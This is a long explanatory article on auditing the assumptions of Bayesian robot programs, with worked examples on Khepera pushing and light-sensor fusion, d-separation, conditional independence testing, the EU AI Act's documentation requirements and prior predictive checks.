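# Auditing the assumptions of a learned system: Bayesian programs compared with neural networks

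## What a Bayesian program declares and what it learns

Bayesian programming is a method for building computer systems that reason with probabilities. The programmer specifies which quantities matter, which depend on which others, and the general shape of each probability distribution. The program then learns the numbers from data. Roboticists in France developed the method in the late 1990s for machines that must act on incomplete information. They and their colleagues later applied it to driver assistance, models of human vision and video game characters.

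The division between what a person writes and what data supply matters to an auditor, meaning someone other than the builder who checks a learned system's assumptions. Neural networks, the dominant kind of learned system today, compute their outputs from many numerical weights, which training adjusts together. A developer can publish every weight without showing readers what assumptions are built into the network. In a Bayesian program, the assumptions are written out in a separate text. How far an auditor can rely on reading that text alone, and whether an auditor could do anything comparable with a neural network, depends first on what the text contains.

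### Joint distributions and independence

Imagine a small robot with an obstacle on its left or its right, near or far, and suppose the robot can turn left or right. That makes three variables with two values each, and so eight combinations. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination, and the probabilities add up to 1. With invented numbers it might look like this:

| Obstacle | Distance | Robot turns left | Robot turns right |
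|---|---|---|---|
| left | near | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| left | far | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| right | near | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| right | far | 0.100 | 0.150 |

With the joint distribution, one can answer any question about the variables by adding and dividing. Suppose the obstacle is on the left and nobody has measured the distance. The probability of a left turn is the sum of the two "turns left" entries for a left-hand obstacle (0.375) divided by the sum of all four entries for a left-hand obstacle (0.5), which is 0.75. One can also reason backwards from the robot's turn to the obstacle's distance. If the robot turns right with an obstacle on its left, the probability that the obstacle is near is 0.025 divided by 0.125, or 0.2.

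Such tables quickly become too large. This one has seven free numbers, since all eight must add up to 1. A table for ten two-valued variables would have 1,023, and each further variable roughly doubles the count. The usual way to reduce it is to assume that some variables are independent. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. Side and distance are independent in this table because the obstacle is near half the time, whichever side it is on.

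Conditional independence is a weaker assumption and a more useful one. Two quantities may be related, and yet, once one knows some other quantity, neither tells anything more about the other. In symbols, A is independent of C given B when

P(A | B, C) = P(A | B)

where the bar means "given". Bessière and Colas (2007), in *Bayesian Programming*, rely on this assumption in a program for a character in the game *Unreal Tournament*. The program tracks seven things about the character's situation, among them its health and its distance from the nearest health bonus. These two may well go together, because a character in poor health goes looking for a bonus. But once one knows that the character is currently searching for health, the program treats its health level as uninformative about the distance. Bessière and Colas call this a first approximation.

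### The parts of a program

A Bayesian program consists of a specification, the parameters learned for it from data, and a question. The programmer writes the specification, which lists the variables, decomposes their joint distribution into a product of simpler distributions, and gives each of those a parametric form. Bessière and Colas use these terms. Lebeltel, Bessière and colleagues (2004) give the fullest account of the method in the earlier *Bayesian Robot Programming*, where they call the specification "preliminary knowledge" and write it as π, with δ for the data. They condition the joint distribution on both π and δ because, in their view, nobody can assign a probability without some preliminary knowledge.

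The decomposition starts from an identity. Sort the variables X₁, …, Xₙ into groups L₁, …, Lₖ. The rules of probability then guarantee that the joint distribution equals P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₂, L₁) and so on, each group conditioned on all the groups before it. This holds for any distribution whatever and so assumes nothing about the world. Assumptions enter when the programmer deletes variables from the right of the bar. For each group Lᵢ, the programmer selects from the earlier variables a set Rᵢ that Lᵢ is supposed to depend on, and drops the rest. The result is the general product formula:

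P(X₁, …, Xₙ | δ, π) = P(L₁ | δ, π) × P(L₂ | R₂, δ, π) × … × P(Lₖ | Rₖ, δ, π)

Each deletion of a variable from a factor is a conditional independence assumption. An auditor can therefore list all these assumptions mechanically by comparing the programmer's product with the full chain-rule factorization and noting which variables are missing from each factor.

Next, each factor needs a form. It may be uniform, with all values equally probable, or Gaussian, a bell curve defined by its mean and standard deviation, or some other function. A factor may also be the answer to a question put to another Bayesian program, which then works like a subroutine. Most forms have free parameters, which are numbers computed from data in a step called identification.

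A question divides the variables into those one wants to know about (Searched), those whose values one has (Known) and the remainder (Unknown). Dropping δ and π from the factors for brevity, the answer is

P(Searched | Known, δ, π) = (1/Z) × Σ [ P(L₁) × P(L₂ | R₂) × … × P(Lₖ | Rₖ) ]

where the sum Σ runs over every combination of values of the unknown variables. The computation fixes the known variables at their observed values, takes a candidate value for the searched ones, multiplies the factors together and adds up the products. It repeats this for every other candidate. Z is the total over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the answers add up to 1. This is the same adding and dividing as in the small table above, where 0.375 was the sum and 0.5 was Z.

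Bayesian programming in this sense is narrower than probabilistic programming, where a model is code, in a language such as Stan or PyMC, that samples unknown quantities and conditions on data. A probabilistic program can have loops and branches, so a reader may have to work out the joint distribution from what the code does. A Bayesian program writes that distribution out as a product. A C++ example by Bessière, in *Bayesian Programming for Robotics*, keeps this layout, with labelled blocks for the variables, the parametric forms, the decomposition and the question.

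### Teaching a robot to push

Lebeltel and colleagues worked with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot that detects nearby objects by infrared. Their first program makes it push objects. They condensed the readings of six front sensors into two variables, Dir and Prox. Dir is the approximate bearing of the closest obstacle and takes 21 values, from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. Prox is that obstacle's approximate proximity and takes 16 values, from 0 for very far to 15 for very close. The robot moves forward at a constant speed and steers only by its rotation speed, Vrot, which takes 21 values, from −10 (fastest to the left) to +10 (fastest to the right).

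The specification fits on one line:

P(Dir, Prox, Vrot) = P(Dir) × P(Prox) × P(Vrot | Dir, Prox)

In the full identity, the second factor would be P(Prox | Dir). The programmers removed Dir from it, reasoning that an object's distance does not depend on its bearing. They declared Dir and Prox uniform because they had no advance information about where obstacles would be. They gave Vrot a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each pair of values of Dir and Prox. They chose a Gaussian because they believed that only one rotation speed is preferable in each situation, though the strength of that preference may vary between situations.

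Counting the free numbers shows how much these declarations constrain the model. A table with no assumptions would hold 21 × 16 × 21 = 7,056 probabilities, of which 7,055 are free.

| Part of the joint distribution | Free numbers without assumptions | Free numbers as declared |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the obstacle (Dir and Prox together) | 335 | 0 |
| Rotation speed, given Dir and Prox | 6,720 | 672 |
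| Whole program | 7,055 | 672 |

The obstacle has 21 × 16 = 336 possible positions, so a distribution over them needs 335 numbers. Assuming that Dir and Prox are independent cuts these to 35 (20 for Dir and 15 for Prox), and the uniform forms remove those 35. For each position, a Gaussian replaces 20 free probabilities with a mean and a standard deviation, so the data have to supply 336 Gaussians, or 672 numbers. The Gaussian assumption therefore removes 6,048 numbers, compared with 300 for independence, the assumption a reader notices first.

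To obtain the 672 numbers, the researchers used a joystick to make the robot push objects around while it recorded Dir, Prox and Vrot every tenth of a second. The numbers are then simple to calculate. As an invented example, suppose the recording contains five rotation speeds for an obstacle at Dir = −5 and Prox = 12: −5, −4, −4, −3 and −4. The program stores only their mean, −4, and their standard deviation, about 0.63.

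Lebeltel and colleagues report that the Khepera learns to push in 20 to 30 seconds. At ten records a second, that gives 200 to 300 records for 336 possible obstacle positions. At least 36 positions therefore have no data, and probably many more, since consecutive readings will often fall in the same position. A position with only one record has a mean but no usable standard deviation. The paper describes how the means and standard deviations are identified but gives no rule for positions without data, although a working robot must do something when an obstacle appears in one.

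Ten times a second, the trained robot reads its sensors, computes Dir and Prox, queries the program for P(Vrot | Dir, Prox), draws a rotation speed at random from that distribution and sends it to the motors. For the invented position above, if we take the height of the bell curve at each whole number and rescale the heights to sum to 1, the robot would turn at −4 about 63 percent of the time and at −5 or −3 about 18 percent of the time each. It therefore turns towards the obstacle at slightly varying speeds.

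When Dir and Prox are both known, their two factors appear in both the sum and Z in the question formula, so they cancel and leave the learned Gaussian for that position. The declarations that Dir and Prox are independent and uniform therefore have no effect on what the robot does in normal running, even if they are badly wrong.

If the proximity reading fails, the program's assumption about distances affects its answer. Lebeltel and colleagues point out that the robot can still try to push, using the question P(Vrot | Dir) and leaving Prox unknown. The program must then sum over 16 possible distances, and because it assumes they are equally probable whatever the bearing, it averages 16 Gaussians with equal weight. If most obstacles are in fact close, those weights are wrong. Similarly, in the small table, the robot turns towards an obstacle on the left with probability 0.9 if it is near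 and 0.6 if it is far. When the distance is unknown, the program's answer is the plain average, 0.75. If obstacles were near 80 percent of the time, the correct answer would be 0.84. To find out whether an assumption matters, an auditor has to ask which questions the system will need to answer.

### One specification, several behaviours

Lebeltel and colleagues also taught the robot to avoid objects and to follow their contours. They kept the same specification and only drove the robot differently during the learning phase. Bessière likewise presents the programs for pushing and for contour following with identical variables, decomposition and forms; only the recorded data differ. In the invented position above, a driver avoiding the obstacle might have produced the speeds 5, 7, 6, 6 and 6. The mean would then be 6 instead of −4, and the robot would turn away from the object instead of pushing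 it.

So an auditor who had only the specification could not tell whether the robot would run into things or avoid them. This is by design, since the method's inventors define a Bayesian program as a way to specify a family of probability distributions, and the data pick out one member. The specification fixes what all the members share. None of these robots can respond to a second obstacle behind the closest one, or to what happened a moment ago, because no variable records either. In any given position, each robot has a single preferred speed. A reader can find these constraints on how the robot may respond without seeing any data, but the difference between pushing and avoiding lies entirely in the 672 numbers.

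### The claim that nothing is hidden

The method's inventors present the explicit text as a major advantage. Lebeltel (1999) already counts the statement of preliminary knowledge among the method's benefits in *Bayesian Robot Programming*, the doctoral thesis in which it began. Lebeltel and colleagues go further in the 2004 paper, arguing under the heading "Obligation to state all hypothesis" that the method compels programmers to express their knowledge of the task exhaustively. They write that there is "no hidden knowledge in either the inference program or the decision algorithm", and conclude that exchanging and discussing models becomes easy and rigorous. They also say the method extends to larger programs, including a night watchman with 41 variables.

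The inference program, the software that answers questions, applies two rules, one for the probability of two things being true together and one that makes probabilities add up to 1. Neither rule contains any facts about robots or obstacles. The decision algorithm only draws a value from the distribution it receives. Any information the robot has about pushing must therefore be in the specification or in the numbers learned for it.

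An audit has to test this claim. The defensible reading is that the specification contains everything about the task that the program uses. It cannot mean that the specification mentions everything that matters, because the same paper opens with the premise that every model of a real phenomenon is incomplete, since variables outside the model always influence what happens. A programmer who leaves out the weight of the objects has in effect assumed something about weight, but no line of the specification records the assumption. The paper sometimes adds information that the specification lacks. Its discussion of the results notes that the robot cannot push an object that is too heavy, and it concedes that the independence assumption for the robot's light sensors is a very strong one.

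Even on that narrower reading, an auditor can still probe the decision rule and the inference software. Lebeltel and colleagues chose to draw speeds at random, but they mention that a robot could instead always take the most probable value. Under that rule, the robot in the invented position would turn at −4 every time and never at −5 or −3. They state their choice in the paper, but it is not part of the specification as they define it, so two robots with the same specification and the same learned numbers can behave differently. The inference software matters because exact answers often take too much computation for large programs, and their engine then uses approximations, including random sampling. The pushing program needs no approximation when both sensor variables are known, since there is nothing to sum.

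### What an audit of assumptions needs

An auditor needs a claim definite enough to be false, evidence that could show it to be false, and a traceable connection from the claim to the system's output. Without that connection, nobody can tell whether an error matters. The declaration that Dir and Prox are independent meets all three conditions. A log of the robot's sensor readings could refute it, for example by showing that close obstacles are mostly straight ahead. The question formula connects the declaration to the output, and the auditor can see from it that the error would be harmless until the proximity reading failed.

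Bessière and Colas give an example in which the assumptions correspond unusually neatly to parts of the formula. They model how a person judges the tilt of a moving surface from the pattern of motion on a screen, and they number their hypotheses. The hypothesis that the surface is probably rigid becomes a Gaussian centred on the motion pattern a rigid plane would produce. The hypothesis that the surface is probably moving little becomes a Gaussian on its motion, centred on no motion. The third hypothesis, that the surface's tilt, its motion and the observer's motion are independent, becomes a set of separate factors. They remark that other researchers commonly make this assumption and that their own model makes it explicit.

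They then compared the model with an experiment that set rigidity against stationarity. In two of the four conditions, people reported the less rigid interpretation more than half the time, and the model gave it a probability above one half in the same two. This agreement is evidence for the hypotheses taken together, but weaker evidence than it may appear, because the authors chose the spreads of the distributions with experimental results in mind, and those spreads determine how much weight rigidity gets relative to stationarity. An auditor can see this only because the program lists the choice of spreads under identification, separately from the hypotheses.

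The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their assumptions. *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. Under point 2(b), providers must describe the system's general logic and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", among them assumptions about the people on whom the system is to be used. They must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters.

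The obligation does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation in its Annex I. Under the amendment, the documentation must still contain at least the elements in Annex IV, though smaller companies may supply them on a simplified form. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it concerns quality management.

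Annex IV does not prescribe a form for the assumptions. A provider could write only that the training data are representative of the intended users, without saying which output would change if that were false. A Bayesian specification would be more useful to the authorities, because each declared independence and distribution shape is a term in the formula that produces the output, and they could alter the term and compute how the output changes.

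## Checking the variables and the independence assumptions

An auditor who has a specification can check its structure before looking at any learned number. The auditor lists the variables, asks what the programmer left out, works out every independence that the decomposition implies, and tests the ones that can be tested with data. The Khepera's light-sensor program is a good first example because it is small and its authors openly doubt its main assumption.

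### Listing the variables

The robot carries eight light sensors, six in front and two behind. Lebeltel and colleagues combine their readings to find the direction of a lamp, which engineers call sensor fusion. The specification has nine variables. L1 to L8 are the readings, each a whole number from 0 to 511, and Theta2 is the direction of the light, in 36 steps of ten degrees. The decomposition is

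P(Theta2, L1, …, L8) = P(Theta2) × P(L1 | Theta2) × P(L2 | Theta2) × … × P(L8 | Theta2)

Theta2 has a uniform distribution. Each reading has a Gaussian distribution centred on a value that depends on the angle between the lamp and the sensor. To find the lamp, the program computes the probability of each of the 36 directions given the eight readings.

The auditor can check this list for missing influences. One that disturbs a single sensor does little damage to the structure, since it just widens the spread of that sensor's readings. One that disturbs several sensors makes their errors move together, but the decomposition assumes those errors are independent. Lebeltel and colleagues name one such influence, the ambient temperature, which affects any electronic device, but they disregard it as a first approximation. The lamp's distance is another candidate. The expected readings depend only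 on the angle of the light, yet a lamp farther away gives all eight sensors less light, and the distance changes as the robot drives around a square one metre across.

### Reading off the independences

In the full chain rule, the factor for L2 would also be conditioned on L1, the factor for L3 on L1 and L2, and so on up to L8, which would be conditioned on all seven other readings. The programmers deleted all 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 of these conditions, one for each pair of sensors. With the deletions, tables for the nine declared factors would have about 147,000 entries in total, while a table of the full joint distribution would have 36 × 512⁸, or about 1.7 × 10²³.

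The deletions may also jointly imply independences that appear in no single factor. To find them all, the auditor draws the decomposition as a graph, with an arrow into each variable from every variable that remains to the right of its bar. A rule called d-separation then gives the implied independences. Three variables are enough to show how it works:

| Graph | Declared product | A and C when B is unknown | A and C when B is known |
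|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B) | usually related | independent |
| Fork: A ← B → C | P(B) × P(A given B) × P(C given B) | usually related | independent |
| Collider: A → B ← C | P(A) × P(C) × P(B given A and C) | independent | usually related |

Any two light sensors form a fork, with Theta2 in the middle. The object-pushing program contains a collider, because Dir and Prox both have arrows into Vrot. The small table of invented numbers in the previous section also has a collider. Side and distance are independent in that table, but when the robot turns right, an obstacle on the left is near with probability 0.2 and one on the right with probability 0.6. Side and distance are therefore dependent once the turn is known.

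In a larger graph, the auditor traces every path between two variables, following arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if it passes through a chain or fork whose middle variable is known. It is also blocked if it passes through a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and the decomposition implies that they are independent given the known variables.

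Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, which dates from 1989, explain why an auditor can rely on this rule. Every independence it finds holds in every distribution with that decomposition. Any independence it does not find fails in at least one such distribution, so the graph alone cannot establish any others. They also give an algorithm that lists all the variables independent of a chosen set, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

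The same paper has a method for finding which declarations a question depends on. Geiger and colleagues give each variable an imaginary extra parent that stands for the numbers stored with it. If d-separation cuts this parent off from the variables being inferred, those numbers cannot affect the answer. In the pushing program, the imaginary parent of Prox can reach Vrot only through Prox. A working proximity reading blocks that path, and a failed one opens it. The auditor can therefore use the graph, without any arithmetic, to reach the earlier conclusion that the declared distribution of distances matters only when the reading fails.

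The last step is to compare the implied independences with data. *DMCD* (2026) presents a method for building causal graphs and uses this step to improve a draft graph. The method derives the independences by d-separation, tests them, and treats each mismatch as a reason to revise the graph. An auditor can do the same with someone else's graph, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) recommend in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*.

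However, a test needs data on every variable in the claim. When the robot is running normally, nobody records where the lamp really is, and without Theta2 the decomposition implies no independence among the eight readings. An independence test on a log of normal operation therefore cannot refute any of the 28 deletions, however long the log is. To test them, the auditor has to run a calibration session with the lamp in known positions.

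### What correlated errors do to the answer

How much harm would a shared influence do? The arithmetic is easiest in a simplified version of the program. Suppose each sensor gives its own estimate of the lamp's direction, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation σ, the same for all eight. If the errors are independent, multiplying the eight Gaussians gives a Gaussian centred on the average of the estimates, with variance σ²/8. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average has a larger variance:

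σ²/8 × (1 + 7ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the bracket equals 3.1, so the true variance is 3.1 times the declared variance. The table shows the effect for an invented σ of 20 degrees.

| | Errors independent, as declared | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the combined estimate | 50 | 155 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1° | 12.4° |
| Margin needed to cover the true direction 95% of the time | ±13.9° | ±24.4° |
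| How often a margin of ±13.9° covers the true direction | 95% | 73% |

The combined estimate is still correct on average, but the program is too confident in it. Its 95 percent interval misses the lamp about 27 times in 100 instead of 5. The eight sensors give only as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Adding more would not help much, because at this correlation a thousand sensors would give no more information than 3.3 independent ones, while the declared variance would keep shrinking towards zero.

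Lebeltel and colleagues point out that the program can detect a broken sensor by computing how probable its reading is given the other seven. This check would miss a shared disturbance, which moves all the readings together so that none stands out. In the simplified version, the gap between one sensor's estimate and the average of the others should have a variance of 1.14σ² if the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is only 0.8σ². The sensors therefore agree with one another better than the independence assumption implies, even though their joint estimate is less accurate than it implies.

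Calibration data can reveal the correlation, if there are enough of them. For each position of the lamp, the auditor subtracts the expected value from each sensor's output and then correlates the errors of two sensors. The usual test statistic for a sample correlation r in n readings is

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and a value beyond about 2 counts as evidence of a real correlation at the 5 percent level. If r comes out at 0.3, then t is about 4.4 with 200 readings and about 1.3 with 20. The larger sample settles the matter, even if the auditor raises the threshold to about 3.2 to allow for testing all 28 pairs. The smaller one does not. If the true correlation is 0.3, a test on 20 readings will miss it about three times in four, and the auditor who takes the result as a pass will have learned almost nothing.

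Testing the average of all eight errors can detect dependence better than testing a single pair. The auditor could average the eight errors in each of the same 20 readings and see how much the averages vary. If their variance is well above σ²/8, the errors are not independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3 and the value used for σ were correct, this test would detect the dependence about 96 percent of the time. It would miss correlations that are positive for some pairs and negative for others, but those would also do less harm to the combined estimate.

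### Different decompositions, identical data

Some decompositions differ without changing the probability of any data. An example with invented numbers needs only two variables, the side the lamp is on and whether one sensor reads bright or dark. One programmer declares P(Side) × P(Reading | Side). From the data, this program learns that the lamp is on the left half the time, and that the sensor reads bright with probability 0.6 if the lamp is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. Another programmer declares P(Reading) × P(Side | Reading). From the same data, this program learns that the sensor reads bright 40 percent of the time, and that the lamp is on the left with probability 0.75 after a bright reading and one third after a dark one.

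The probability of a left-hand lamp and a bright reading is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in the first program and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 in the second. The programs also give equal probabilities for each of the other three combinations. Any joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order, so more data would never favour one program over the other.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that any two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two parents are not linked. A chain can therefore be swapped for a fork, but neither can be swapped for a collider. By this criterion, the light-sensor graph has eight equivalents, each made by reversing one arrow so that it runs from a reading to Theta2. Reversing two arrows would create a collider at Theta2 and so imply different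 independences, which could be checked against calibration data.

This ambiguity is harmless for most audits of Bayesian programs, because every answer comes from the joint distribution and equivalent decompositions can produce the same one. It becomes a problem when someone reads the arrows as causes. If an arrow from L1 to Theta2 meant causation, covering the sensor would move the lamp. Checking a causal reading takes other evidence. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026), Orchard and colleagues test whether a given causal graph is the true one by looking at how extreme values spread between variables.

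Verma and Pearl's result applies when the numbers in each factor can take any values. If both programmers declare a particular shape for the factors, such as a Gaussian, their two decompositions may represent different families of distributions, and one may fit the data better. The better fit depends on the Gaussian assumption, so an auditor should not report it as a finding about independence.

### Variables nobody measured

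If the calibration shows a correlation between the errors of two sensors, the auditor knows that the declared independence is false but not why. Temperature, the lamp's distance and electrical interference between the sensors would all produce such a correlation. Averin and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in causal research, where an algorithm that assumes there are no unmeasured common causes will draw a direct link between two variables that share one. A programmer who added an arrow from L1 to L2 might correct the joint distribution for the calibration conditions, but the correction could fail as soon as the temperature varied by a different amount.

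Unmeasured variables can also hide a dependence, most simply by staying constant. At the robot's normal rate of ten records a second, 200 readings take 20 seconds. The room will hardly warm or cool in that time, so temperature will shift every reading by a fixed amount and add no correlation. The t of 4.4 holds only if the shared influence varied from reading to reading as it does in use. An auditor has to spread the calibration over the range of temperatures and lamp distances the robot will work in. Otherwise, the 200 readings may be less informative than 20 well-chosen ones.

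Dependence can also disappear when effects cancel. Averin and colleagues give an example in which X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects are exactly opposite. In an invented example, a sensor's voltage rises by 2 units for each degree of warming, and a circuit triples the voltage and subtracts 6 units per degree. The output is then independent of temperature, although temperature affects it in two ways. Verma and Pearl cite a result that, under reasonable assumptions, such coincidences have probability zero. Those assumptions are reasonable for nature but less so for electronics, where engineers add compensating circuits to make effects cancel. If the circuit drifts, the dependence returns, and a test done before the drift would not have revealed that risk.

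### Why every test needs an assumption

There is also a mathematical limit on how well independence assumptions can be tested. A test is valid at the 5 percent level if it reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time whenever the independence holds. Its power against a particular dependence is the probability that it reports dependence when that dependence is present. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether two variables are independent given a third, continuous variable. They proved that if the joint distribution is assumed only to have a density, a valid test has at most 5 percent power against any dependence, however strong the dependence or large the sample. Such a test is no more likely to detect dependence than a procedure that ignores the data and reports dependence at random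 5 percent of the time.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. In it, C is a continuous random number, A is C's thirtieth decimal digit plus random noise, and B is the same digit plus separate noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and C appears to have nothing to do with it. But C's exact value determines the digit, and given the digit, A and B are independent. Shah and Peters show that for every real conditional dependence there are cases like this one, where the variables are conditionally independent but appear not to be, and that any given test will fail to distinguish at least one of these cases from the real dependence. If the test avoids false alarms on that case, it must also miss the real dependence.

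For the light sensors, the imitation would be a lamp whose direction, in its thirtieth decimal place, sets the errors of two sensors at once. No engineer would take that seriously. But ruling it out means assuming something about how sensors behave, and the theorem shows that a useful test cannot do without some assumption of this sort. Several would serve:

- **Separate values.** If the conditioning variable has distinct values instead of a continuous range, the auditor can group the data by value and run an ordinary independence test in each group. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that such tests can limit false alarms at every sample size and still detect any dependence eventually.
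- **Smoothness.** If the sensors behave almost identically for nearby lamp directions, the auditor can compare readings taken at nearly the same direction. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, sort the data into small bins, shuffle one variable within each bin, and check whether the real pairing shows a stronger association than the shuffled ones. They find that even bins of two readings cost only a limited amount of power.
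- **One known distribution.** If the auditor already knows how L1 behaves for each lamp direction, simulated readings of L1 can serve as the comparison. A Bayesian program declares exactly this distribution, but the test is then only as good as the declaration.
- **A known shape.** If the errors are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation is the same as independence. The t test above relies on this.

Theta2 has 36 separate values, so an auditor can directly test the independence that the program declares. The assumption is false even for perfect sensors, because a real lamp can be anywhere within a ten-degree step. By the program's own formula, a sensor's expected reading changes by 29 percent of its range as the light moves from 40 to 50 degrees off the sensor's axis, so two sensors on the steep parts of their curves will vary together within one step. To separate this rounding effect from the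 effect of temperature, the auditor can put the lamp at a few exactly repeatable positions. The conditioning variable is then discrete, but the result covers only those positions.

He and colleagues doubt that the theorem explains why these tests so often fail in practice. For the widely used tests they study, they trace false alarms to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the conditioning variable. The same problem can arise with the robot. If the declared curve is too low for two sensors at the same lamp directions, both sensors' errors will be positive there, and the auditor will find a correlation that has nothing to do with temperature. The auditor should therefore check the curve before concluding that the independence assumption is wrong.

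Shah and Peters propose a test that tolerates moderate errors of this kind. It predicts each of the two variables from the conditioning one by any suitable method and tests whether the residuals have zero covariance. The test is valid for large samples, under mild further conditions, if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. But it can detect only dependence that makes the average covariance nonzero. If the residuals move together when the lamp is in front and in opposite directions when it is behind, the covariances could cancel out.

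The theorem's limit is milder if an auditor accepts a weaker guarantee about false alarms. Many practical tests guarantee only that, for each independent distribution, the false alarm rate will eventually settle at 5 percent, with no single sample size that is enough for all of them. Sutherland proves that no such test can detect every dependence either. But there is a test of this kind that eventually does better than chance against every dependence, and is eventually certain to detect any dependence above a size chosen in advance. This suits an audit, where the aim is to find correlations large enough to spoil the answer. Without further assumptions, though, the auditor cannot know how many readings this will take.

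### Assumptions in the formulas for Dir and Prox

All these checks start from the listed variables, and in the pushing program two of those are the product of earlier calculations. The robot has six front proximity sensors, with readings Px1 on the far left to Px6 on the far right, each from 0 to 1,023 and higher for closer objects. Lebeltel and colleagues compute Dir and Prox from them with formulas written by hand:

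Dir = Floor [ (90(Px6 − Px1) + 45(Px5 − Px2) + 5(Px4 − Px3)) / (9(1 + Px1 + Px2 + Px3 + Px4 + Px5 + Px6)) ]

Prox = Floor [ max(Px1, …, Px6) / 64 ]

where Floor means rounding down to a whole number. The paper gives these formulas in its description of the robot. They are not part of the specification, which gives only the range of each variable.

The formula for Dir works well for a single obstacle. With only a wall on the far left (Px1 = 900), Dir is −10 and Prox is 14. If there is also an equally close wall on the far right (Px6 = 900), the two terms cancel and Dir becomes 0, while Prox stays at 14. The program treats this as an object close by and straight ahead. A robot trained to avoid obstacles would then turn towards one of the walls, although the way between them is clear. If the right-hand wall is a little farther off (Px6 = 600), Dir is −2, even though the closest obstacle is still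 on the far left. No term in the decomposition contains the assumption that there is one obstacle at a time, so an auditor who altered each term in turn would not find it.

The formulas also contradict the specification. Dir and Prox are calculated from the same six readings, so in a graph that included those readings, they would share parents and d-separation would not imply that they are independent. Arithmetic confirms the dependence without any data. If nothing is in range and all six readings are 0, Dir is 0. A faint object on the far left with a reading of 1 gives a Dir of −5, and the same object close up gives −10. The bearing therefore depends on the distance, although the decomposition treats them as independent.

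The range of Dir has a smaller mismatch. The fraction is always less than 10, so rounding it down can never give +10, the highest declared value. An object on the far right gets at most 9, while its mirror image on the left gets −10. So 16 of the 336 obstacle positions for which the program is supposed to learn a Gaussian can never occur. This does no harm in normal running, because the robot uses the same formula to learn and to act.

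Calculated variables also occur outside robotics. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* gives waist-to-hip ratio as an example, and notes that such variables are extremely common in health and social science but have had little attention in work on graphs. An auditor can deal with them by asking for the code that computes each variable, adding its inputs to the graph and repeating the checks. In the pushing experiment, this would require a new recording, because the learning data contain only Dir, Prox and Vrot. Nobody can tell from a Dir of 0 and a Prox of 14 whether the robot was facing one object or passing between two.

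## Checking the distribution shapes, the priors and the learned numbers

After checking the variables and the independence assumptions, an auditor still has to examine the shape of each distribution, the priors and the learned numbers. A prior is the distribution a program gives to an unknown quantity before it uses the data. The program combines the prior with the data to produce the posterior. In the pushing program, most of the constraint comes from the declared distribution shapes.

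Statisticians call the routine for building and checking such models Bayesian workflow, and its current textbook is *Bayesian Workflow* by Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026). An auditor can borrow three checks from it: simulating data from the priors before fitting, simulating data from the fitted program to compare with real data, and changing one assumption at a time to see how much the answer changes. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) write in *Statistical Workflow* that the purpose of checking is to explore a model's problems. They see little point in trying to reject the model, because they take just about all models to be wrong. An auditor can work the same way, but also has to ask whether a problem changes an answer that someone will use.

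### Simulating data from the priors

A prior predictive check needs no real data. The auditor draws a value for each unknown number from its prior, generates an artificial data set from those values, and repeats this many times. Someone who knows the subject then judges whether the artificial data look plausible. According to Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, extreme values in the simulations help identify priors that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong place.

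The check can find faults that a reader of the specification would probably miss. In *Prior specification for regression models*, Bürkner and Vehtari (2025) analyse the reaction times of 18 people during a week of severely restricted sleep. One of their models treats reaction time in milliseconds as a straight-line function of days. Its prior for the reaction time on an average day is a Gaussian centred on 250, with a standard deviation of 100. They then model the logarithm of reaction time instead, at first keeping the same priors. But 250 is now a logarithm and corresponds to e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, milliseconds, which is far longer than the age of the universe. The mistake is obvious in simulated data. Bürkner and Vehtari replace the prior with one centred on 5, which corresponds to about 150 milliseconds.

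Priors that are weak individually can also combine into a strong one. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a paper that preceded the textbook, shows this with logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes. In its simplest form, the model adds up one coefficient for each feature that a case has and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a case has one feature, a typical sum is about 1 or −1, which gives a probability of 0.73 or 0.27. If it has seven, the standard deviation of the sum is √7, or about 2.6, and the typical probabilities become 0.93 and 0.07. Because all cases share the same coefficients, they tend to have the same outcome. In the paper's simulations of 100 cases, the share of "yes" outcomes varies widely with 2 features but is usually close to 0% or 100% with 15, so 15 vague priors together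 amount to a strong assumption that almost every case will have the same outcome.

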